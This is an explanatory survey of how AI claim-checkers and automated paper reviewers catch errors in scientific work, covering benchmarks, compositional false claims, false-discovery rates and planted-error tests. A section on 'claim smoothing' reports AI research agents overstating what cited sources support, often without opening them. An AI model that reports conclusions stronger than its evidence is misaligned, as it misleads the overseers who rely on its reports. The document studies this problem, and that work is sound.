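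Even experts in the same field often disagreed about feasibility. A second expert scored each claim, and agreement was initially 0.56 on a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. When one expert considered a claim feasible and the other did not, the expert who wrote it revised the wording, and sometimes the score, in response to the other's comments. Agreement then rose to 0.74.

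Costello and colleagues tested three OpenAI models, o1, o3 and GPT-5, without web search. Each newer model did better than the one before, but none agreed with the experts as closely as the experts agreed with each other. More recent models may have closed the gap. Even a perfect score would show only that a model matched the experts' opinions, since the benchmark does not include experiments to test the claims.

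A verdict of "infeasible" gives an overseer a strong reason to doubt a claim, provided the checker is reliable. A verdict of "feasible" is much weaker evidence for the claim, because it doesn't show that anyone achieved the result, and an AI system that invented a measurement could easily choose a plausible number.

### When a checker answers "uncertain"

A checker can avoid mistakes by refusing to commit itself. This can distort the false-discovery rate, which is the share of accepted claims that are false:

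false-discovery rate = false claims accepted / all claims accepted

Consider two hypothetical checkers that each examine 100 claims, half of them true.

| | Cautious checker | Decisive checker |
|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 | 45 |
| False claims accepted | 0 | 5 |
| Claims rejected | 0 | 50 |
| Claims marked "uncertain" | 98 | 0 |
| False-discovery rate | 0% | 10% |

The cautious checker has a false-discovery rate of zero, but it leaves a person with 98 claims to judge. If it accepted no claims, the rate would be undefined, because it would be zero divided by zero.

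*Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2026, shows this happening with real models. It tests whether teams of AI agents that criticise and try to refute scientific claims accept fewer false ones. It covers biomedical claims, simulated statistical experiments and judgements of whether an idea was new. The teams rejected or left open many more valid claims, mainly because they often answered "uncertain". In many of the tests, the false-discovery rate was undefined.

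Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o became too cautious when they worked in these teams. GPT-5.4 accepted nearly every claim, with a false-discovery rate of 75%. A checker that accepts every claim has a false-discovery rate equal to the share of false claims in the test, so the 75% probably reflects the mix of claims as much as the model's judgement. Letting models repeatedly revise their own work also did not help and raised the false-discovery rate for every model tested.

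GPT-5.4 was the cautious model in the study by Sadeghi and colleagues, where it withheld verdicts on a third of the supported claims. Its caution evidently depends on the task and the surrounding system, so developers cannot safely assume that a model that is cautious on one benchmark will be cautious elsewhere.

"Uncertain" is sometimes the right answer, as it was for the heart-drug argument before the decisive trial. A fair test therefore has to include both claims that the evidence settles and claims that it leaves open. It should report how often the checker gives a definite verdict, how often those verdicts are wrong, and how often it answers "uncertain" when the evidence is clear. Without all three figures, a checker can look reliable because it rarely gives a definite verdict.

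### What a verdict cannot show

A claim can match its source even when the source is wrong or incomplete. For example, if a paper had cited the pilot study of the heart drugs to show that patients tolerated them well, a verifier would have marked the claim "supported", although two of the drugs turned out to increase deaths.

A checker may also miss that a paper was later corrected or retracted. DeepSciVerify discards any document that begins as a retraction notice or correction, so that it does not mistake the notice for the paper. Sadeghi and colleagues do not describe any step that checks whether the cited paper itself has been retracted. The system could therefore mark a claim as supported by a retracted paper.

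The same problem can arise within a single paper. If authors accidentally swap the labels of two curves and then describe the figure as labelled, the text and figure will agree even though both are wrong. Bao and colleagues tried to catch inconsistencies by comparing each figure or table with other passages in the paper. In one case, this revealed that a table gave 80.52% where the text gave 85.52%. But they found a relevant passage for only 184 of 352 claims, and the comparison raised their system's score by 0.1 percentage points. This method also cannot catch a mistake that the authors repeat throughout the paper.

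New results pose a different difficulty because there may be no literature to compare them with. Ding and colleagues note that no existing benchmark can certify a hypothesis when nobody has made the discovery or run the relevant experiment and no quick test is available. Similarly, when the scientists who wrote claims for SFBench tried to write new feasible claims, these tended to be either obviously feasible or impossible to agree on without an experiment.

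When a checker relies on the literature, "not settled" may be the correct verdict on a paper's main result, whether that result is real or fabricated. A checker that treats missing support as a sign of error will flag original work along with fabrications. To tell the two apart, an overseer needs evidence from the research itself, such as its data and code, or an independent attempt to repeat it.

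## Claims whose parts check out but whose whole does not

A checker can read every number in a study correctly and still accept a false claim, because many claims also depend on how the numbers relate. Suppose a trial tested a blood-pressure drug in equal numbers of younger and older patients. The table shows the average fall in blood pressure, in mmHg.

| Patients | Drug | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
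| Under 65 | 12 | 2 |
| 65 or over | 14 | 8 |
| All | 13 | 5 |

The authors claim that the drug lowered blood pressure more than placebo did and worked better in older patients. The bottom row confirms the first part. The second part is wrong, because the drug itself accounts for a drop of only 6 mmHg in older patients and 10 mmHg in younger ones. Older patients' blood pressure fell further on the drug (14 mmHg against 12), but it also fell further on placebo (8 against 2). No single cell contradicts the claim, so to find the error a checker has to subtract the placebo figure from the drug figure in each age group's row and compare the results.

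### Strict checking and the shortcut

Liu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *When Verification Fails*, compare two procedures for judging such a claim. They treat a claim c as a set of constraints, c₁ to cₙ, all of which must hold for the claim to be true. Strict checking tests every constraint against the evidence E:

accept c if, for every cᵢ, some part of E supports cᵢ

The supporting part can be one sentence or several taken together. If the evidence does not address a constraint, strict checking rejects the claim, just as it would if the evidence contradicted the constraint. Logicians call this rule the closed-world assumption. Under the opposite rule, the open-world assumption, a checker accepts any claim that the evidence does not contradict.

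The shortcut tests only the most prominent constraint, c*, which is the one that a single piece of evidence addresses most directly:

accept c if a single piece of E supports c*

In the blood-pressure claim, c* is the statement that the drug beat placebo, because the bottom row is enough to decide whether that statement is true. A checker using the shortcut would accept the whole claim based on that row.

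Liu and colleagues prove that strict checking and the shortcut get the same score on a benchmark whose false claims each alter one prominent element of a true claim, such as a number or the direction of a trend. Strict checking tests every constraint, including the altered one, and the shortcut tests only the altered element, so both reject the false claims. Both accept the true claims because the evidence supports all their constraints. A model's score therefore cannot show which procedure the model uses.

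They disagree only when the evidence supports a claim's prominent constraint but contradicts another. Liu and colleagues call such claims "compositionally infeasible" or "compositional false claims".

| Claim about the trial | Strict checking | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| True: "Blood pressure fell more on the drug than on placebo, and the gap was larger in younger patients." | Accept | Accept |
| Ordinary false claim: "Blood pressure fell less on the drug than on placebo, and the gap was larger in younger patients." | Reject | Reject |
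| Compositional false claim: "Blood pressure fell more on the drug than on placebo, and the gap was larger in older patients." | Reject | Accept |

The proof is sound, but real benchmarks only roughly meet its condition. Claims in SciTab, the benchmark about tables, typically take several steps to check, so looking at one cell would often not be enough to refute even an ordinary false claim.

Two of the same researchers, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), found more direct evidence that benchmarks rarely require a checker to combine facts. In *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?*, they had GPT-4o-mini explain its verdicts on 30,400 examples from nine datasets. Most explanations matched the claim to a passage that stated or contradicted it. Few combined information from several sentences, although one dataset of news summaries required this about half the time. The study may exaggerate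 the pattern because it discarded the 21% of examples on which GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the answer key, which probably included many of the harder cases.

### Testing models on compositional false claims

Liu and colleagues made compositional false claims from SciTab, SciVer (only its claims about a single chart) and NLI4CT, a benchmark of claims about breast cancer trials. For each true claim, GPT-5-mini built a graph with three layers. The bottom layer held five facts stated directly in the source. The middle layer held three statements that each combined at least two of these facts, and the top layer held three conclusions that each combined at least two of the middle statements. GPT-5-mini then changed one statement in the middle or top layer, left the five facts unchanged, and wrote a false claim based on the change.

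In one example, a chart shows that an object-detection model clearly beats a baseline at one level of image noise. The false claim is that it does so at most of the noise levels on the chart. One of the researchers checked all the generated claims and kept 203 about trials, 200 about tables and 180 about charts. Most of the discarded claims were ambiguous.

Some of the remaining claims may not require combining facts. For example, one trial accepted only Japanese women, and the false claim was that women could enrol "regardless of their geographic or ethnic background". A single line in the trial's entry criteria contradicts this. The error is less prominent than a wrong tumour size would be, but a checker can find it by reading further.

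The table shows the share of false claims that eight models rejected, with ordinary false claims before the arrow and compositional ones after it.

| Model | Trials (NLI4CT) | Tables (SciTab) | Charts (SciVer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.1% → 88.7% | 93.0% → 91.0% | 92.5% → 87.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 91.1% → 84.7% | 92.0% → 82.5% | 84.5% → 73.4% |
| o4-mini | 91.1% → 76.8% | 88.0% → 77.0% | 87.8% → 63.4% |
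| GPT-4o-mini | 85.1% → 73.4% | 81.0% → 67.0% | 59.2% → 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 86.6% → 73.9% | 89.0% → 74.0% | 87.3% → 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.6% → 82.3% | 91.5% → 83.5% | 90.6% → 76.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.6% → 86.2% | 92.5% → 89.5% | 94.8% → 83.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.1% → 84.7% | 90.5% → 87.5% | 91.1% → 85.9% |

Every model did worse on the compositional claims in all three benchmarks. The drop was 12.7 to 26.7 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Flash but only 2.0 to 5.4 points for GPT-5.4. With about 200 claims in each group, chance alone could produce a difference of five or six points, so none of GPT-5.4's three drops is convincing by itself, but together they suggest a small real effect. Even a small drop can matter to an overseer, because it can be large relative to a low starting rate of missed errors. GPT-5.4 accepted 5.9% of the ordinary false claims about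 trials and 11.3% of the compositional ones, nearly twice the rate.

Liu and colleagues also tested Qwen3, a family of open models of different sizes. The gap was generally smaller in larger models, but it did not disappear. On SciTab, with randomness in the models' answers turned off, it fell from 59.5 points for the smallest model to 8 points for the largest. On the trial claims, the largest model still rejected 93.6% of the ordinary false claims and 73.4% of the compositional ones, a gap of 20 points.

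Compositional false claims tend to be longer than ordinary ones, which might have made them harder to judge. To test this, the researchers rewrote 50 ordinary false claims from each benchmark in a longer, more formal style. The models rejected these about as often as the originals, so length and style probably do not explain the drop.

The low scores don't prove that the models use the shortcut. A model that always used it would accept every compositional false claim, but all eight models rejected more than half of them. A model that checked every constraint but often made mistakes when combining facts would also do worse on these claims. The distinction matters to developers because telling a model to check every constraint might stop it from using the shortcut, but would not help a model that can't combine facts correctly.

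### Finding the facts and combining them

To distinguish between these explanations, Liu and colleagues gave the models parts of the graphs along with the claims and the original evidence. If the models had only missed the relevant facts, listing those facts should have helped.

| Added to the evidence | Effect on rejecting compositional false claims |
|---|---|
| Basic facts only | No consistent improvement: about the same for trials, slightly better for tables, worse for charts |
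| Basic facts and the statements combining them | Some improvement on all three benchmarks |
| The whole graph, including the conclusions | Nearly perfect for trials and tables, but no better than no graph for charts |

The list of basic facts did not reliably help, but the statements combining them did. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models had the facts they needed but failed to combine them. For the blood-pressure claim, the helpful additions would be "the drug's effect was 10 mmHg in younger patients" and "the drug's effect was 6 mmHg in older patients". With these, a model only has to compare 6 with 10.

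The near-perfect scores with the whole graph are less informative, because the graph contained the correct version of the statement the researchers had changed. The models only had to spot a direct contradiction, as they would with an ordinary false claim. A claim checker could try to write the intermediate statements itself before giving a verdict, but this would be harder for it than for GPT-5-mini, which started from a claim known to be true.

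Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, also found that a checker can fail even when it has all the evidence. They tested a small open model on general fact-checking claims. When the system searched small collections of relevant evidence, it wrongly answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the evidence settled. The model had received the complete evidence for 33 of them. The causes differed from those in Liu and colleagues' study. In 15 of these 33 cases the model withheld a verdict, and in the other 18 the system's validation rules overturned a definite verdict.

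Finding evidence is still a problem outside such favourable tests. When Pavlíček and colleagues made the same system search full collections, including about 20 million Wikipedia passages, its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. Liu and colleagues supplied the evidence for every claim, so their results apply only after a successful search.

A model can know the dates of the first telephone and the first flight and still get wrong which came first. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) studied such failures in *Composition Collapse* and attribute a substantial share of them to limits on how much computation a model does while writing its answer. If they are right, letting a checker reason for longer might help more than giving it more documents.

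### Stricter instructions and false alarms

Liu and colleagues next tried four prompts to make Gemini 3.0 Flash check more strictly. One gave it the closed-world rule, under which a claim fails if any part is unsupported, and another gave it the open-world rule. The other two had the model split the claim into parts before applying one of these rules.

With the strict prompts, the model rejected more of the compositional false claims, but also more of the true ones. Splitting the claim before applying the strict rule made the model stricter still. Even then, it rejected compositional false claims less often than ordinary false ones.

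The researchers plotted the share of true claims accepted against the share of false claims accepted, and the results for all the prompts fell along a single curve. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had seemed much better at rejecting compositional claims, but with its ordinary prompt it was on the same curve. A checker that simply rejected more claims would move along the curve, and would be above it only if it were better at telling true claims from false ones.

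The scores on chart claims show the same thing.

| Model | True claims accepted | Compositional false claims rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 78.4% | 73.4% | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.9% | 87.7% | 71.8% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 75.6% | 60.6% | 68.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52.6% | 83.1% | 67.9% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected far more of the false claims than Gemini 3.0 Flash did, but their averages are almost identical because Claude also rejected nearly half of the true claims. GPT-5.4's drop on charts was small, but it also rejected many true claims about them. At its error rate, it would raise about 22 false alarms on a paper with 50 true claims about charts.

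Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen3 model on compositional examples, but this did not solve the problem either. The model became more likely to reject claims in general, without getting better at reasoning about how their parts fit together. The researchers suspect that most training tasks reward a model for finding one piece of supporting evidence, and few require it to check every part of a claim.

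Their analysis of the models' written reasoning somewhat supports the idea that models stop checking too early. A language model scored how thoroughly each explanation tested the claim's constraints, from 0 to 100. For compositional claims about trials, Gemini 3.0 Flash's explanations averaged 91 when it correctly rejected the claim and 65 when it wrongly accepted it. But one of the four scoring criteria was whether the verdict followed from the gaps the model had noticed, so a wrong verdict could itself lower the score. The scores also agreed only moderately with a human annotator's.

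Tests of later models found the same trade-off between missed errors and false alarms. For *SciReview*, a benchmark presented at ICML in 2026, experts wrote passages and other experts inserted plausible errors that readers can find only by working through the reasoning again. GPT-5.4 found 62% of the errors on average, but its score fell to 10% when a single false alarm disqualified an attempt. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 45% under that rule, and no model found every error in more than one passage. The rule is harsh, and the experts chose some errors because leading models had missed them in earlier attempts, so the scores probably understate how useful these models would be on ordinary text.

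### Unsupported combinations in AI-written reports

Liu and colleagues built their false claims to be difficult, so their results don't show how often such claims occur naturally. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found similar errors in reports that AI systems wrote on request. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if the cited documents support part of it but not its full strength or breadth.

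In one report, an AI system recommended three techniques for making a language model cheaper to run and concluded that using all three together "ensures" that very large models stay fast. The cited documents showed that each technique could reduce costs in particular settings. None reported a test of all three together, and each technique adds some work, so the combined savings might be less than the sum of the separate savings. A checker that verified the claims about each technique separately would have found support for all of them.

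To measure smoothing, Singha Roy and colleagues extracted the main conclusions from each report. One AI agent searched the cited documents for evidence supporting each conclusion, and another searched for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored each conclusion from 1 (not smoothed) to 5, with 3 or more counting as a material problem. The table shows the range across four sets of research questions.

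| System | Conclusions scoring 3 or more |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 23–32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25–27% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

These figures also include simpler faults, such as stating a narrow result too broadly, and they may be too high. A person who scored a sample of the same conclusions agreed with only 62% of the model's judgements that a conclusion had a material problem. Even so, the problem seems common enough that it would come up regularly when checking AI-written science.

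This happened partly because the systems barely read their sources. On one set of questions, Luna opened 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%, relying on search results for the rest. When the researchers gave each system the full documents and told it to match its conclusions to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5. Neither the documents nor the instructions alone helped nearly as much.

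### True statements in a misleading order

A text can also mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose a hospital's infection rate fell before it introduced a new disinfectant. A report could list these events in reverse order: "The hospital introduced a new disinfectant. Its infection rate fell." Both sentences are true, but together they suggest that the disinfectant reduced infections.

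*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark of this kind of deception. It contains 1,303 examples based on summaries of books and television programmes, in which true statements appear in an order that implies a false chain of events. The paper measures how well automatic evaluators rank accurate versions above misleading ones, where 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is a perfect ranking.

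FActScore, which checks a text one atomic claim at a time, scored about 50%, as one would expect when each claim is true on its own. The best existing evaluator reached 64%. Zheng and colleagues then added a check on the order of events, but their new method scored 65%, leaving most of the problem unsolved. They used models that are now old, such as GPT-4o-mini, and stories differ from scientific papers. However, a newer model that judged each sentence separately would still approve both sentences about the hospital.

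True statements can mislead the model doing the checking as well. In *TruthTrap*, Shafiei, Saffari and colleagues (2026) gave models questions along with hints that were factually correct but misleading. The models chose the option the hint pointed to up to 77% of the time.

The hospital report and the blood-pressure claim show different weaknesses in checking claims one by one. The hospital report only implies its false relation, so a list of atomic claims leaves it out. To catch it, an extractor would have to add "The infection rate fell after the hospital introduced the disinfectant", which the hospital's records would contradict. The blood-pressure claim states its false relation openly, so the list would include that relation, but the checker could still get the verdict wrong by comparing 14 with 12, a mistake that better extraction would not prevent.

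To catch both errors, a checker would have to list the relations as claims and work out the intermediate results before judging them. Showing those results would also help an overseer. An overseer could confirm the two subtractions in the blood-pressure table in a few seconds, but might never think to do them if the checker displayed only a verdict. The checker could not do this for every relation, so it would have to start with the ones the main conclusion depends on. It can identify those only if it has recovered the structure of the argument.

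## Finding errors in whole papers

Checking a whole paper is harder than checking a single claim because nobody tells the checker where to look. The only serious error may be a wrong sign in an appendix, or a sample size that differs between the abstract and a table ten pages later. The checker also has to avoid flagging hundreds of sound statements.

Real errors, which came to light after publication, and planted errors, which researchers insert, have different strengths and weaknesses as a test.

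| | Real errors | Planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers know about them | The authors admitted them | The researchers inserted them |
| Whether they resemble ordinary errors | Yes, but only the ones somebody noticed | Uncertain |
| Whether a checker could look them up | Yes, if a correction or retraction is online | No |
| Whether a clean copy exists for measuring false alarms | Rarely | Yes, the original paper, though it may have errors of its own |

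*Beyond Imitation* (2026) describes a way to insert contradictions into papers automatically. It gives the third row as a reason for planting errors, because a web search cannot reveal an error that exists only in the researchers' copy.

### Errors that authors admitted

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced SPOT, a benchmark of real errors, in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. They started with 14,000 withdrawn papers and with comments from PubPeer, a website where readers report problems in published papers. They kept only papers from 2024 or later whose authors had admitted an error that a reader could see in the paper itself. This left 83 papers with 91 errors, of which 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. There were 37 errors in equations or proofs, 27 duplicated or manipulated images, 18 mismatches between numbers, and 9 errors of other kinds.

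Ten models read the papers and listed every error they could find, with its location. A reported error counted as correct only if its location was right and a language model confirmed that it described the known error. OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the known errors (recall), but only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one (precision).

The precision figure may be too low because Son and colleagues counted every flag that didn't match a reported error as false, even if the error was real. They considered unreported errors very unlikely after examining some of the models' answers with experts. But later work on published AI papers found several confirmed mistakes per paper, so some of o3's "false" flags could have been correct.

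Detection rates also varied widely by type of error. Given four attempts, o3 found 62.6% of the errors in equations and proofs at least once, but none of the duplicated images. GPT-4.1, which did much worse overall, found 44.4% of the duplicated images. Models also rarely found the same error again when they reread a paper. Over all error types, o3 found 18.4% in a single attempt and 37.8% in at least one of four. A reader who ran it only once would therefore miss many errors it could find, but running it four times would produce four lists of mostly unmatched flags.

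### Google's Paper Assistant Tool

Google's Paper Assistant Tool tries to get the benefit of repeated readings without the extra false alarms. Jayaram and colleagues explain that a single call to a model may run out of room for detailed reasoning before it has checked a long proof. Separate calls don't fully solve this, because they may all spend their effort on the same pages. The tool instead works in stages:

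1. One agent divides the paper into segments with a common theme, such as theory or experiments. Segments can overlap, and their pages need not be adjacent.
2. The same agent gives each segment a computing budget, with more for dense or difficult material.
3. Reviewing agents check the segments in depth. Each concentrates on one segment but has the full paper for reference.
4. Another agent merges the reports and removes duplicates. It also uses Google search to catch criticisms that rely on papers or theorems that do not exist.

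Jayaram and colleagues tested the tool on part of SPOT. It found 89.7% of the errors, compared with 55.2% for a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model this version of the tool runs on. They list both figures beside the 21.1% from the original SPOT study, but that comparison exaggerates the progress since 2025.

| | Original SPOT test | Paper Assistant Tool test |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 91, of six types | 29, all in equations or proofs |
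| Fields | Ten | Mathematics and computer science |
| What counted as finding an error | The right location and a matching description | A description of the same logical problem |
| Best recall | 21.1% | 89.7% |
| Precision | 6.1% | Not reported |

The newer test left out the images that o3 could not judge and kept the type of error o3 handled best. Its grader was also more lenient, accepting mathematically equivalent descriptions. This seems fair, and one of the researchers checked every grade, but it raises scores. A closer comparison is o3's 62.6% on equation and proof errors, although that figure covers all 37 such errors, allows four attempts and uses the stricter grader.

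The comparison with Gemini 3.1 Pro is fairer, because both systems read the same 26 papers and had the same grader. The tool found 26 errors and a single Gemini call found 16. With so few errors, the tool's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 96%, but a gain this large is unlikely to be chance. In one pure mathematics paper, about dual Banach spaces, the Gemini call accepted a false claim on which the main theorem depended, while the tool constructed a counterexample. Jayaram and colleagues did not test how many errors Gemini would find if called many times, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the pipeline and how much from the extra computation.

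The errors were also public before the test. The retraction notices may have been in Gemini's training data, which could have raised both scores. The tool's final search step could also have returned a notice, and Jayaram and colleagues do not describe any safeguard against this.

The missing precision figure matters most for an overseer. A tool that found 26 of 29 errors would be very useful if it raised one false alarm per paper. If it raised 50, its recall would be the same, but hardly anyone would read its reports to the end.

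### What authors thought of the tool

Surveys of authors give some idea of how accurate the tool's criticisms are. Google offered it to people submitting papers to the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) in November 2025 and to ICML in January 2026. Both versions used an earlier model, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, and the STOC version checked only mathematics. The two versions reviewed more than 4,700 submissions in total.

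| Authors' answers | STOC (124 authors) | ICML (733 authors) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92% |
| Found the feedback very or mostly helpful | 93% | 91% |
| Considered the feedback mostly or entirely factual | 56% | 65% |
| Learned of a significant error in theory that took over an hour to fix | 12% | 35% |
| Ran new experiments because of the feedback | No figure | 31% |

Some of the errors were serious. Vijay Vazirani, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, credited the tool with finding "a subtle though fatal bug in my algorithm" in time to fix it. Jayaram and colleagues suggest that more ICML authors reported errors in their theory because ICML is not a theory conference and its papers may be less rigorous.

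The answers cover fewer than one in five submissions, and authors who found the tool useful may have been more likely to reply. The survey also can't measure recall, because authors don't know about errors that both they and the tool missed. The third row comes closest to measuring precision. More than a third of the authors in each group did not consider the feedback mostly factual, yet over 90% found it helpful, so they were evidently willing to put up with many bad criticisms to get a few good ones.

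Authors are unusually well placed to sort through a report of errors in their own paper. Someone who has spent months on a proof can often dismiss a mistaken criticism in a minute. A person overseeing an AI-written paper lacks that familiarity and could take far longer to sort through a similar report.

### How often flags on published papers are right

Experts can measure precision more directly by checking the flags. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts examined 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had flagged in 60 published AI papers. They confirmed 263, a precision of 83% and an average of more than four mistakes per paper. Some could plausibly have changed a paper's results or their interpretation. But if a typical paper contains four mistakes, an overseer learns very little from being told that a paper contains an error, so the checker also has to identify which errors matter.

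Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University compared AI criticisms of papers with human ones. Scientists judged that 86.2% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, compared with 83.7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 81.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. These rates fall between the 92.3% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer and the 79.1% for its lowest-rated one. The models also raised slightly more significant points on average than either human group.

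A reviewing system can become more precise by making fewer criticisms. On a benchmark of 78 papers, CMU found that its own system made an average of 4.7 criticisms per paper with a precision of 95.5%, compared with 11.1 at 59.8% for the Stanford Agentic Reviewer and 18.6 at 57.6% for OpenAIReview. At those rates, the CMU system would give a reader four or five correct criticisms per paper and almost no wrong ones, while OpenAIReview would give about 11 correct ones and eight wrong ones. Someone deciding which papers to read more closely might prefer the shorter list, but someone about to rely on a particular result might accept more wrong criticisms to get more correct ones.

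False alarms do less harm when people can recognise them quickly. *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?* (Castillo-Ramirez, 2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and all five mistakes were real. One was in a proof in Castillo-Ramirez's own 2023 paper, and a co-author had already noticed that mistake. Castillo-Ramirez points out that a reader can confirm a specific counterexample in minutes, whereas certifying every proof in a paper could take weeks. But nobody checked the other papers closely enough to find out what the AI had missed.

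Automated error counts across large collections of papers are harder to interpret. *From Euler to Today* (Rivin, 2025) used an automated system to look for errors in mathematics papers on the preprint server arXiv. It reported 2,347 errors in 20,666 papers on dynamical systems (11.4%), 2,271 in 23,761 papers on numerical analysis (9.6%) and 228 in 3,720 papers on category theory (6.1%). It also reported errors in seven works by the 18th-century mathematician Leonhard Euler.

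These rates depend on how often the system is wrong. A system that wrongly flagged one sound paper in ten would produce similar figures even if every paper were correct. The paper's abstract also has an error that a claim checker ought to catch. Rivin calls category theory's 6.1% the lowest rate of any field, just after giving 3.6% for geometric topology.

### Tests with planted errors

Researchers can measure recall by planting errors in papers, without waiting for someone to discover existing mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) inserted 100 errors into 10 psychology papers and gave them to leading models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93, so they often found different errors. A person could catch more errors by combining their reports, but would also have to sort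 through every system's false alarms, which Litvak did not measure.

All seven errors that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of changing it. An inserted error usually conflicts with something else in the paper, so a checker can find it by looking for the conflict, but a deletion may leave no conflict to find. To notice that a paper never mentions how many participants dropped out, a checker has to know that the paper should have mentioned it. Hidden assumptions are hard to find for the same reason.

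Reviewing systems do much worse when they aren't told to concentrate on errors. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a test on 115 papers from a dataset by Dycke and Gurevych, who had altered one finding, result or conclusion in each. A system got credit only if its review listed the error as a weakness. The best system, which used a model with 8 billion parameters, found 27% of the errors. AI-Scientist-v2 found 21% with a model about 50 times larger.

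Most of the best system's failures came from missing inconsistent numbers or getting the direction of cause and effect wrong. In other cases, it recorded the error in its working notes but left it out of the final review, so an overseer who read only the review would not learn of it.

At the other extreme, two news reports in late 2026 described models that found nearly every error in medical papers and easily outperformed human reviewers. The primary source is a preprint from a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California. According to a Russian news report, *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026), the team tested 15 language models on papers about clinical trials, and the models found between 53% and 99% of the methodological errors, compared with about 27% for people. GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%,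 and Claude Opus 5.5 found 99%.

The human reviewers and the models were tested separately. The models' test extends a 2008 study in which 607 reviewers each assessed three papers without knowing that researchers had planted errors in them, according to Geekweek's *Koniec błędów w pracach medycznych?*, a Polish report on the same preprint. The 27% appears to come from that study. The models may have seen the old papers in training, so Rust's team added trials published in 2026 with the same 14 types of error. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors in the original test and up to 99% in the newer papers, so memorization probably does not explain its success.

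These results are still strong evidence that current models notice standard flaws in clinical trials, such as faulty randomisation, more reliably than ordinary reviewers do. But a list of 14 well-known flaws is close to a checklist, and models are good at working through checklists. The detection rates also don't measure how many sound features of a trial the models criticised. As Гоменюк notes, an error in a paper doesn't always mean the underlying study was fundamentally flawed.

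### What makes detection rates vary

Detection rates for planted errors range from about a quarter to nearly all, but these studies used different papers, errors and models. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) compared 12 reviewing systems under similar conditions. They used 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers, all posted online after the models' training data ended. For each paper, they made three altered copies, each with four planted errors, and kept a clean copy to test for false alarms. The 357 planted errors were of four types and three levels of severity.

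| Type of error | Subtle example | Blatant example |
|---|---|---|
| Citation | A cited rate changes from 14.3% to 16.5%. | A cited upper limit becomes a lower limit. |
| Number | The top of a range in the abstract changes from 0.34 to 0.35. | The abstract refers to 140 galaxies when the study covers 14. |
| Mathematics | A plus sign in a minor term becomes a minus sign. | The formula 1/(1 − v²) becomes 1/√(1 − v²). |
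| General | "Effect" becomes "affect". | The abstract contradicts the results. |

A panel of three language models judged whether each review had identified each error. To test the panel, one of the researchers made the same judgements for one paper without seeing the panel's answers. The researcher and the panel agreed in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the panel counted the error as found and the researcher did not, so the detection rates may be slightly too high.

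The table shows the percentage of errors that each of five systems found, with astrophysics before the slash and machine learning after it. All five had the same detailed instructions, or close equivalents. Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and fetch papers, used Claude Opus 4.7. Skepthical, the researchers' own system, combines models from three companies with required checks by tools.

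| System | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11 / 27 | 58 / 58 | 45 / 62 | 36 / 58 | 37 / 51 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53 / 72 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Code | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |

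Citation errors were the hardest to find, especially in astrophysics, because the evidence is in another paper. A model without tools can catch one only if it has already learned the contents of the cited work. Models seem to have learned the machine-learning literature better, and general knowledge was enough to expose more of the citation errors there, such as crediting a famous method to the wrong paper.

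Severity mattered less consistently. Averaged over the capable systems, detection of citation errors in astrophysics rose from 9% for subtle errors to 24% for blatant ones, and detection of number errors from 54% to 72%. General errors did not follow this pattern. In machine learning, systems found 81% of the blatant general errors and 71% of the subtle ones, but only 45% of those in the middle category. The "subtle" errors here were typos and similar slips, while the middle category included more important errors, such as conflicts between a paper's methods and its results. Part of a system's total score therefore reflects proofreading.

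Instructions made a large difference. Zubeldia and colleagues compared a one-sentence request for a referee report with a 471-word prompt that listed the four types of error and a 5,946-word prompt that also explained how to look for them. The table again gives the percentage of errors found, first in astrophysics and then in machine learning.

| System | One sentence | 471 words | 5,946 words |
|---|---|---|---|
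| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12 / 11 | 21 / 49 | 37 / 51 |
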